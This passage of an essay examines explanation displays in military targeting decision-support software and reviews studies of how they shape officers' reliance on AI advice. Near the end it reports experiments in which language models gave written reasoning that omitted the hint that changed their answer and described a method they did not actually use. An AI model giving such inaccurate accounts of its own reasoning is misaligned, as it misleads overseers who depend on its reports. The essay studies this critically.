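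Software can find the inputs that mattered most by changing or hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. A method called LIME fits a simple model to the results of many small changes to approximate the complex model for similar cases. This can reveal that an answer has a bad basis. If the label depended mostly on the truck being near a depot, an officer who knows that the depot closed last month can discount the label. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives a similar example, in which an operator knows that a robot combines satellite imagery with ground sensors and can therefore take over when someone has compromised the sensors. A list of weighted inputs does not show whether the inputs were accurate.

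Designers can produce stated reasons from templates that insert the values the software used, or have a language model write them. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and the paragraph may not describe what produced the answer. Reasons in favour of a recommendation also leave out the case against it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that such reasons cause over-reliance, because readers tend to believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that explanations that give a rule or a comparable example also often made people rely more on the AI's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

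Software can show what would have changed its answer by searching for a small change in the inputs that produces a different output. If a two-metre difference in length would change the label, the officer knows to measure the truck. But other changes might also have altered the answer, and the one shown may be impossible in practice. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 288 people deciding on loan applications. Participants found explanations of what would have changed the answer harder to understand, but these explanations reduced their mental effort and made them rely on the AI more, particularly when the AI was right. Showing the weighted inputs made people no more accurate than other kinds of AI help did.

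### Checking and reassurance

An explanation feature can raise reliance by letting the officer check the recommendation, for instance by finding a launch tube in the photograph. It can also raise reliance by reassuring the officer, who assumes that the system has good grounds and approves without checking. Either effect could narrow an approval gap, as the added information did in the second Israeli experiment.

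A feature that helps officers check recommendations should lead them to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, whereas a feature that only reassures them should lead them to accept more of both. Officers can check a recommendation only if the feature looks different when the recommendation is wrong, and if they have the knowledge and time to notice. A photograph too blurred to distinguish a launcher from a crane can reassure an officer, but it doesn't help the officer check the recommendation.

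An officer who approves a target at 95% confidence and refuses one at 60% is relying on the score without checking anything about the target. If the scores are accurate, the officer will still rely on the software more when it is more likely to be right. But the officer will also approve a wrong identification if the software gives it a high score.

### The US Army's agent transparency model

In 2014, Chen and colleagues published the *situation awareness-based agent transparency model*, a guide to what software should show the person supervising it. They developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory from a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation: they perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The model has three matching levels of information, which Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe in *Humans and Autonomy*:

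- **Level 1:** what the software is doing and what it proposes.
- **Level 2:** the reasoning behind the proposal.
- **Level 3:** what the software expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the model in a simulation. Participants directed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats on 24 missions, and for each mission the software recommended one plan and offered a second. In eight missions, participants saw only the basic plans. In another eight, they also saw the reasoning, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. In the remaining eight, they saw uncertainties as well, such as how fog might affect speed.

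The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, which participants received in messages. According to Bhaskara, participants accepted correct recommendations 87% of the time when they saw the reasoning, about 11 percentage points more than when they saw only the basic plan. Showing them the uncertainty as well raised this only to 89%. Barnes and colleagues report that participants also accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reasoning, with or without the uncertainty. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise.

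This pattern would be expected if participants checked the software's reasoning, and the task was well suited to checking. Participants could read a message about the commander's intent and then see that the software's reasoning had not taken it into account. But an officer who knows only what the DSS displays about a building has no other information to check the software's reasons against.

Later tests of the model gave mixed results on how much to show. In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, information about uncertainty improved decisions, mostly by helping participants reject wrong plans, but it did not significantly raise their trust. In experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, showing uncertainty brought no advantage. Wright and colleagues tested software that suggested new routes for a convoy. A short reason, such as dense fog in the area, reduced over-reliance,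 but performance worsened when the software added how old the report was. An operator who learns that a fog report is an hour old still doesn't know whether the fog has cleared. Bhaskara reviewed five studies from this period and found that showing the software's reasoning generally helped, but adding more information sometimes did harm.

### A display that people could check

Researchers have since used similar tasks with many more decisions per person. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 200 missions each. For each mission, students had 25 seconds to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a factor, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or miscalculated its effect.

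In half of the missions, a detailed display showed every factor the software had counted and how much each had added or subtracted. A student could find a mistake by comparing this display with the map. The detailed display raised acceptance of correct advice from 86% to 91% but barely changed rejection of wrong advice, which went from 72% to 73%.

Both checking and reassurance may have been at work. A method called *signal detection theory* separates how well people distinguish right advice from wrong from how ready they are to agree with any advice. Tatasciore and colleagues found that the detailed display increased both. A rough calculation from the average rates shows what each change would have done alone:

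| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple display** | 86% | 72% |
| **Detailed display** | 91% | 73% |
| **If students had only distinguished advice better** | 89% | 77% |
| **If students had only become readier to agree** | 88% | 68% |

By this estimate, the students got better at spotting bad advice, but they also became readier to agree, which cancelled most of the benefit. Agreeing more often was sensible in this task, where three-quarters of the advice was right and accepting bad advice was no worse than rejecting good advice. It would be dangerous for a strike that requires 80% certainty, because advice that is right 75% of the time cannot justify the strike without further evidence.

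About half of the students also saw how confident the software was, and knew that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. This information did not improve their performance overall. When the software was highly confident, students accepted more of its correct advice (91%, against 87% when it was somewhat confident) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64%, against 74%). Students who had the detailed display still rejected only 67% of the highly confident mistakes.

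Other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues cite show people both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Pilots who saw a system's current confidence in its advice on icing were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, more detailed displays made people worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong and less likely to reject wrong advice. The displays seem to have reassured people without leading them to check the advice.

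### Imagery analysts and a table of statistics

In one experiment in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), 75 professional imagery analysts began counting four-door sedans in blurry satellite pictures, and 47 finished. Some saw only an AI's count. Others saw a table of statistics for six models, each with its own count, and had to work out which model fitted best. Analysts with the table averaged 3.94 counting errors, compared with 6.06 for those without it.

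Analysts with the table were more accurate but kept no closer to the AI's count than the others did, so the result fits neither checking nor reassurance. They could hardly have used the table to check the count, because it did not show which vehicles the AI had counted. The statistics were invented, and the AI's counts were random numbers scattered around the right answer. Hood suggests that the more accurate participants worked harder on the task. Analysts may have gone back to the picture because the display puzzled them, but a puzzling display might just confuse an officer with only seconds to decide.

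Hood concludes that professionals who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated advice, even though they did better with it. The evidence for this is mixed, because the statistical analysis links the detailed format to less dislike of the AI, while Hood describes a strong emotional preference for the simple format in the discussion.

In a second experiment, Hood asked 124 current and former business analysts and editors to count mistakes in a text, and let half of them choose between simple and detailed advice from an AI. Of those given a choice, 68% chose the simple format. Hood reports that the people who could choose disliked the AI less and, whichever format they picked, were about as accurate as people who had to use the detailed one.

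Having a choice also kept more people in the experiment. Of those who could choose, 89% finished, compared with 45% of those who could not. This makes the accuracy results harder to interpret, because those who stayed without a choice may have been unusually motivated. The size of any gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because the monograph prints identical averages for counting errors and for self-rated reliance. Letting people choose the format may make them more willing to use a system, but the experiment is weak evidence that having the choice improves their decisions.

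Presentation can affect reliance even when it adds no information. In two other experiments, Hood asked online participants to judge invented film posters with AI advice, given either in words, such as "likely", or as a percentage. Participants whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted more advice when the format changed between the practice and the real task.

### Soldiers shown the software's uncertainty

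Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested uncertainty displays on 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29 of them. A figure in uniform walked towards each soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from the camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Each soldier also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

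In one part of the experiment, only a plain box marked the figure. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the software's estimate of the probability that the figure was an enemy. Eight filled dots, for example, meant about 80%. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

Gardony and colleagues expected the displays to make soldiers more accurate, but found little evidence of an overall effect. The displays did seem to matter when a figure in clear, unmixed camouflage started at the greater distance:

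| | "Enemy" decisions that were wrong | "Friend" decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Box only** | 18% | 38% |
| **Box and bar** | 39% | 39% |
| **Box and dots** | 33% | 37% |

The soldiers seem to have been cautious about calling a figure an enemy when they saw only the box, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training in avoiding friendly fire. The displays removed this caution without making "friend" decisions noticeably more accurate. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the software more when they could not see the target well. But soldiers took only 3.3 seconds on average to decide, so they probably acted on the software's earliest and least accurate estimates, which can mislead even when the display shows their uncertainty honestly.

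The increase in wrong "enemy" decisions could also be due to chance. It comes from one subset of the trials, and the plausible range for the box alone (6% to 34%) overlaps with the range for the dots (20% to 47%). Still, it is a reason not to assume that soldiers become more cautious when software displays uncertainty.

### Hidden, default and absent explanations

Officers may never look at an explanation they have to open, but an explanation that is always visible takes up space and attention. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the study, 263 civilians with no medical training read about emergencies and chose which casualty to treat. They then saw what a simulated decision-maker had chosen in similar cases and rated how much they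 trusted it. One group could open an explanation with a button, another saw it by default and a third received none.

The differences between the groups could all have been due to chance. When the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 0.94 times as high in the group with the explanation on display, and 0.64 times as high in the group with no explanation, as in the group with the explanation behind a button. The decision-maker's agreement with the participant had a clearer effect, multiplying the odds by 1.87 in the group with the button.

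In Smith and colleagues' pilot, having no explanation, compared with having a button, multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 after the decision-maker disagreed with the participant and by about 0.90 after they agreed. These estimates suggest that explanations helped more after a disagreement, although Smith and colleagues suggest the opposite. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the pilot does not show when an explanation matters most.

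The pilot also provides little evidence about reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject advice. The emergencies had no single right answer either, so the pilot couldn't test whether participants' trust was justified. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares chat and dashboard explanations for operators who look for attacks on drones. Its design is more informative because it records the operators' decisions before and after they use either one, so it can score reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

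## When explanations raise trust without improving judgement

An explanation can lead people to accept advice they would otherwise have refused, whether the advice is good or bad. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

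At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, much as people later distrusted the forecasting model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Students who knew why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Knowing why an aid fails is of little use without knowing how often it fails. Suppose that a student working alone misjudges 20 slides in 100, and that the aid gets 30 wrong, mostly because it mistakes shadows for people. A student who hears about the shadows, finds the mistakes forgivable and accepts every answer will go from 20 errors to 30. Another student might check each slide for shadows and overrule the aid where they appear. This could reduce the errors to fewer than 20, but it takes extra work on every slide.

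If the aid had misjudged only ten slides, even the first student would have done better by accepting every verdict. An army that tests an explanation only with an accurate system will therefore see distrust fall and decisions improve, but it will not learn how the explanation affects trust and decisions when the system is poor.

### Convoy routes and the age of a report

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the convoy experiment in which a short reason helped but adding the age of the report did not. Sixty students and local residents in Florida supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Software recommended leaving the planned route 18 times, and six of those recommendations were wrong, for instance because a danger had passed. Messages from a commander contained everything participants needed to spot the mistakes. The simulation paused while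 they decided, but between decisions they had to watch camera feeds for threats.

One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago the software had received the report. The table includes a second experiment, with 60 other people and more information on the map.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
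|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted** | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| **Experiment 1: right advice rejected** | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| **Experiment 1: trust rating (12–84)** | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted** | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| **Experiment 2: right advice rejected** | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| **Experiment 2: trust rating (12–84)** | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, the short reason cut acceptance of wrong advice by about two-thirds and hardly affected acceptance of right advice. It probably worked because participants could see what to check. Someone who read that the software was avoiding a bomb could look for the commander's latest message about that bomb.

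Adding the age of the report raised acceptance of wrong advice again, by 25 percentage points. With only 20 people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 45 points. Six of the 12 participants who chose correctly all 18 times had also seen the age, so the extra line may have helped some people and misled others.

Wright and colleagues think the age made the situation ambiguous, so participants deferred to the software. Their data also fit a shift of attention from the route to the convoy's surroundings, since the group that saw the age answered questions about the surroundings better than the group that saw only the reason. The participants who saw the age don't seem to have rushed, since all three groups took about eight seconds per decision.

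Participants' ratings would have been a bad guide for an army choosing between these displays. The group that saw only the reason made the fewest mistakes, with fewer than half as many wrong acceptances as the group that also saw the age. But it trusted the software less and reported more frustration and time pressure.

The second experiment marked dangers on the alternative route as well as the planned one, and the software's reasons listed every danger and its weight. These longer reasons made no significant difference. People who saw no reason now accepted only 17% of the wrong advice, but rejected 31% of the right advice. Overall they chose correctly 13.2 times out of 18, compared with 14.1 in the first experiment.

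A rough signal-detection calculation from these averages suggests that the fuller map mainly made people more willing to refuse advice, while their ability to tell right advice from wrong stayed about the same. The short reason in the first experiment did improve that ability. The experiments are only loosely comparable, because they had different participants and the second group had to weigh dangers that sometimes favoured opposite choices.

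In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants understood, trusted and liked a simple written explanation of the algorithm more than a flowchart or annotated tables. They adjusted their trust to the software successfully but still performed worse, possibly because the software's incorrect answer had become the starting point for their own. Even well-judged distrust may therefore not protect people from a faulty system. An officer who has seen a house outlined as a command post may likewise keep looking for signs of a command post after deciding not to trust the software.

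### Accepting more of everything

Wright and colleagues' short reason worked selectively, but explanations often don't. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people and the AI were about equally accurate on tasks such as reading-comprehension questions. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it.

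The equal accuracy matters when the person and the AI disagree. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must then be right. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of the disagreements, so a person who defers to the AI more often gains as many correct answers as they lose. But if the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 34 questions in 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. The person could then raise their score from 70% to 90% by always deferring, without thinking about the questions.

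When the AI in an experiment is very accurate, an explanation that is merely persuasive can look helpful. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier studies in which explanations improved performance.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have found little average benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than with the AI's answers alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Whether the AI provided explanations made no reliable difference to that result.

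Explanations can change people's decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero, because gains from accepting more right advice can cancel losses from accepting more wrong advice. Few of the pooled experiments resemble a decision to strike.

### When checking is cheap enough

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is largely a choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, and rely on the AI when the effort isn't worth it. They can engage by doing the task alone or by checking the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. In this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

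A simplified version shows how this works. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *v* the effort of checking, and suppose that checking always exposes a mistake. Relying on the AI without checking costs *qL* on average, so checking is worthwhile when

*v* < *qL*

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a wrong answer is as bad as ten minutes of wasted work. Relying on it then wastes the equivalent of two minutes per task on average. Without an explanation, people may only be able to check an answer by doing the whole task. If that takes one minute, they should do it, and they will catch the AI's mistakes with or without an explanation. If it takes five minutes, they should rely on the AI. An explanation they can verify in one minute would change their behaviour on the five-minute task but not on the one-minute task. An explanation that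 takes four minutes to verify would not change their behaviour on either task.

Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because working through the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone. For reading-comprehension questions, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. In another experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. Checking the list meant estimating the calories in each ingredient, which was about as hard as judging the whole meal.

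Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. With easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI equally with or without an explanation. With harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and did so more when they were easier to understand. In a study with 114 people, over-reliance also fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

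These results are good evidence against the claim that explanations always make over-reliance worse or leave it unchanged. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because its walls are all on the screen and anyone with enough patience can prove whether a proposed exit is right. An officer who studies a target file for an hour may still not know who is inside the house. An explanation can't make a recommendation easy to check if the evidence needed doesn't exist or isn't in the file.

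In war, an officer may also misjudge these quantities. One who never hears about mistaken strikes may put *L* too low, and one who has heard that the system is 90% accurate will put *q* at 10%, even if the true figure is different. A quota raises *v*, because time spent on one file leaves less for the others. An officer in that position could rely on the software too much without being lazy or especially trusting.

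An explanation can also make checking feel easy without making it effective. If a display gives one fact in support of a nomination, the officer can confirm it in seconds and feel that the nomination has passed a test, but how strong that test was depends on what the display left out.

### One target file, simplified three ways

Suppose a DSS nominates a two-storey house as an armed group's command post. The officer sees the label "command post" and a score of 91%. The only reason shown is that a commander's phone connected from the house on four nights.

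The file also contains evidence that the officer does not see. A van that had earlier visited a weapons store was parked outside the house twice. But an informant has placed the group's command post in a different district, and drone pictures show people carrying trays out of the house at dawn, as they might if it were a bakery.

The display leaves out contrary evidence. Suppose the house had a one-in-five chance of being a command post before any of these reports, or odds of 1:4. Suppose also that the phone record is six times as likely if the house is a command post as if it isn't, and the van sightings are four times as likely. If the reports are independent, these two raise the odds to 6:1, or 86%. The informant's report is four times as likely if the house is not a command post, and the trays are twice as likely. Including them lowers the odds to 3:4, or 43%. An officer who requires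 80% certainty would approve the strike based on the display but reject it after seeing all the evidence.

This can happen even if designers don't intend to mislead anyone. A feature built to explain why the software nominated a house will search for evidence that supports the nomination. It will leave out the informant's report because the report isn't a reason for the nomination.

The single reason also hides the many correlations behind the score. Suppose the model combined 200 weak signals, including electricity use at night, visitors before dawn and the calling habits of nearby phones, and that removing the record of the commander's phone lowered the score only from 91% to 88%. An officer who confirmed that the phone was in the house would have checked very little of what the score depends on. Most of the score comes from night-time activity that a bakery would also produce. An officer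 shown "busy at night, visitors before dawn" might think of a bakery at once, but probably would not if shown only "commander's phone".

Nobody can read two hundred signals, so the display had to simplify them. But it showed the signal that sounds most like a reason to a human, even though that signal had little effect on the model's output. A summary that grouped the signals and named the group with the most weight would have been just as short.

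The score comes without an error rate, so the officer can't tell how often nominations with a score like 91% turn out to be right. Suppose later intelligence confirmed or refuted 50 earlier nominations with scores between 90% and 95%, and 30 of them (60%) were right. Given the small sample, the true rate is probably between about 46% and 74%, so a score of 91% should not by itself satisfy an officer who requires an 80% chance that the nomination is right.

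A model's accuracy score can be misleadingly high because models do better on the examples they learned from than on new ones. The income-prediction model that Behzad and colleagues built was 90% accurate on its training data and 80% accurate on data it had not seen, even though all the data came from one American state and one year. A targeting model trained in one city and used in another, or used after the enemy has changed its habits, could lose far more accuracy. Behzad and colleagues also cite research in which presenting high accuracy figures uncritically led people to trust AI too much.

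Checking the officer's screen for false statements would find nothing wrong, because the phone was there and the model did compute 91%. Even an officer with 20 seconds per target has time to confirm the phone record, which takes only a few seconds, but doing so could hardly have exposed the mistake.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A *faithful explanation* describes what produced the system's output. The reason about the phone is not faithful, because the model would have nominated the house without the phone record. The record is genuine, so an explanation can consist of true facts and still misdescribe how the software reached its answer.

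Programmers can test whether an explanation is faithful by deleting the factor it names and seeing whether the output changes, but deleting one factor at a time can miss factors the model used. If the phone and the van were each enough for a nomination, deleting either one would leave the output the same, although the model used both. Programmers would have to delete them together, and with 200 signals there are far too many combinations to try them all.

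Language models make the problem harder because of how they produce their reasons. A language model writes text one piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model generates an explanation in the same way, with the original question and answer now part of its input. It can therefore give sensible reasons for the answer whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. This process does not require the model to consult a record of its earlier computation.

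Experiments in 2025 showed that a language model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, gave models questions that included a hint about the answer and had them write out their reasoning before answering. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually did not mention it. That year, Anthropic researchers also traced the internal steps by which a model added two-digit numbers. The model estimated the rough size of the total along one path and computed its last digit along another. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

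Neither experiment shows that written reasoning is worthless. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps must help produce the answer. Reasons that a model writes after answering are more doubtful, because they can't have contributed to the answer. Newer models may behave differently, so an army would have to test the particular model it uses.

A DSS may use one model to classify the house and a language model to write the paragraph beneath the label. If the language model receives only the label and the file, it can describe what in the file would make a person believe that the house is a command post, but it has no access to the signals that led the classifier to that label. Its paragraph could report those signals correctly only by luck, unless the designers also give it a record of which inputs mattered. Even then, it might leave some of them out to make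 the explanation clearer.

An officer reading a language model's explanation of a classifier's label can't tell whether it gives the classifier's actual reasons. Faithful and unfaithful explanations can cite the same records in the same confident tone, and the officer can't look inside the classifier to check. The explanation may also seem to be a second opinion. An officer who thinks "the system says it's a command post, and the analysis agrees" has counted the label twice, because the language model wrote the explanation to support that label.

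An unfaithful reason can still contain useful evidence, since the commander's phone bears on what the house is whether or not the classifier used it. But the officer can't use the reason to predict the software's mistakes. After approving several houses based on phone records, the officer may conclude that the system is good at tracking commanders. The software could then nominate another house that is busy at night and give a van or an informant's tip as the reason, and nothing on the screen would show that it had picked a second bakery.

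## Choosing explanations for a targeting interface

The interface affects how often officers approve a wrong target or refuse a right one, though no design can eliminate either error. The main choices are how much explanation to show, whether to show it unasked, whether to show it before officers have formed their own view, whether to include evidence against the nomination, and whether officers may change the settings.

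### What each choice costs

Wood points out that a brief explanation leaves things out, while a complete one takes time and may require an officer to be trained as a programmer as well as a soldier. Wood also describes an image classifier that highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that counted towards "Siberian husky" and the parts that counted towards "transverse flute". The two highlighted pictures looked almost the same, so someone shown only one could have found it a convincing explanation for either answer.

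Some designers show only part of an explanation so that people have to finish the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts, and found that it reduced over-reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which partial solutions protected people from wrong answers less well than complete ones did. Designers therefore have little reason to hide part of an explanation that an officer has time to check.

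Showing advice only on request keeps the screen clear. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 80 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. When people had to press a key to see its answer, they did so for only 27% of pairs. They did slightly worse on pairs the AI judged correctly and perhaps slightly better on pairs it misjudged, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An officer who is confident but wrong has no reason to press the key, so an explanation that warns of a mistake should appear automatically.

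Showing officers the evidence against a nomination helps most when the nomination is wrong. But most files contain something that doesn't fit, so officers will also refuse some genuine targets, and they may stop reading the warnings if every nomination has one. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* found the first problem among pharmacists, who became more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions that an AI had advised them to accept when it displayed its uncertainty. An interface could ask the officer to consider the most likely innocent explanation instead of listing every doubt. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that some doctors already have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

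People may like an interface more if they can adjust it, as Hood's editors and business analysts did. But an officer with a quota has a reason to turn off whatever slows the work, and an army that has tested one version of a screen knows little about the others. One compromise is to always show some information, such as the age of the sources and the strongest evidence against the target, and let officers adjust the rest.

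### Answering or waiting before seeing advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

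Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the same material.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong choice** | – | 64% | 48% |
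| **Trust in the AI (1–5)** | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| **Would like to use the system often (1–5)** | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| **Found the system complex (1–5)** | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people's accuracy on those fell from about 72% to 67%. In 100 questions, people would follow about four fewer wrong suggestions but reject nearly four more right ones. These effects roughly cancel out for decisions about meals. For strikes, the designs would be worthwhile if approving a wrong target did four times as much harm as refusing a right one.

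People disliked the forcing designs less than the paper's abstract suggests. They found them more complex, but the small differences in trust and liking could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. But someone who distrusts an AI for any reason will reject more of its wrong answers, so this doesn't show that effective designs put people off. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment can't show which is best.

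Later tests of similar designs have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on those decisions. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy still fell by 7% when the AI's advice was wrong, and rose by only 3% when it was right.

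*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case, while those who committed to their own answer first scored 82% and took 688 seconds. Both differences could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 percentage points higher. Nearly all the doctors in both groups enjoyed using the AI. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group did with it, so doctors usually gained by following it. The trial didn't score the AI's wrong advice separately.

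In the same trial, the researchers told the language model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced the analysis anyway. If a DSS passes the officer's first view to a language model, the model's second opinion may simply repeat that view.

A 30-second delay on each of 50 nominations adds only 25 minutes to a day's work. The harder problem is that an officer can't judge a building from an outline on a map. A commit-first design would therefore have to show the source data, ask for the officer's view and only then reveal the software's label and score. That view still would not be fully independent, because the software would have chosen the building and probably the source data too.

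### One warehouse on three screens

Suppose a DSS nominates a warehouse beside a market as a rocket store. An armed group did keep rockets there, but it has moved them, and displaced families now sleep inside. The officer requires 80% certainty. Consider three versions of the screen:

- **Score only:** "Rocket store, 88%."
- **Score and one reason:** "Rocket store, 88%. Trucks from a rocket unit unloaded here."
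- **Full display:** the score, a drone video of the trucks (19 days old), an intercepted call about "the store by the market" (16 days old), and, as contrary evidence, yesterday's photograph of children and bedding at the door. A line below reads: "Of 60 tested nominations scoring 85–90%, 42 were right."

With ten minutes, the officer can also search the intelligence database. The table shows when the officer could catch each mistake in this nomination and two others that such a file might contain.

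| Mistake | Score only | Score and one reason | Full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The score overstates the system's accuracy** | No | No | 30 seconds |
| **The evidence is old** | Ten minutes, with luck | Ten minutes | 30 seconds |
| **Families have moved in** | Ten minutes, with luck | Ten minutes, with luck | 30 seconds |
| **The trucks unloaded next door** | Ten minutes, with luck | Ten minutes | Ten minutes |
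| **The crates never held rockets** | No | No | No |

An officer who sees only the score can do little in 30 seconds beyond checking that 88 is more than 80. With ten minutes, the officer might have time to find yesterday's photograph, but would see no reason on the screen to look for it.

With ten minutes, the officer could use the single reason to find the video, notice its date and check which door the trucks used. With 30 seconds, the officer can't make these checks, so the reason doesn't help and may do harm, because it is true and sounds convincing. Noah Sylvia argues in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that a certainty score is not enough, that the commander must understand why the model chose the target, and that other kinds of intelligence should corroborate the choice unless certainty is close to 100%.

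The full display would give the officer good reason not to approve within 30 seconds, because the tested rate of 70% is below the officer's threshold and the only recent evidence suggests a shelter. The officer could not confirm from any screen in 30 seconds that the rockets are still there, so a quick look is a better basis for setting a nomination aside than for approving it. With ten minutes, the officer could watch the video and request a new drone flight. If the flight showed both rockets and families, the target would be genuine, and the officer would have to judge whether destroying it justified the deaths.

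The full display has its own risks. An officer might refuse all 60 nominations with a tested rate of 70%, losing 42 genuine targets to avoid 18 mistakes. Reviewing each nomination for ten minutes would distinguish some of the targets from the mistakes, but it would take ten hours. Showing the age of the sources could also backfire, as it did in the first convoy experiment. "No supporting evidence in the past 16 days" might work better than a bare date because the officer would not have to work out what the date means, but it would need testing.

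### Should explainability be compulsory?

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that lawful targeting depends on explanations. He makes the case in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), which shares its main title with a conference paper by Sullivan and Ricket (2024). Sullivan's argument rests on three duties in the law of war:

- **Distinction:** commanders must honestly judge whether someone is a lawful target, which is difficult if they don't know the facts behind the software's answer.
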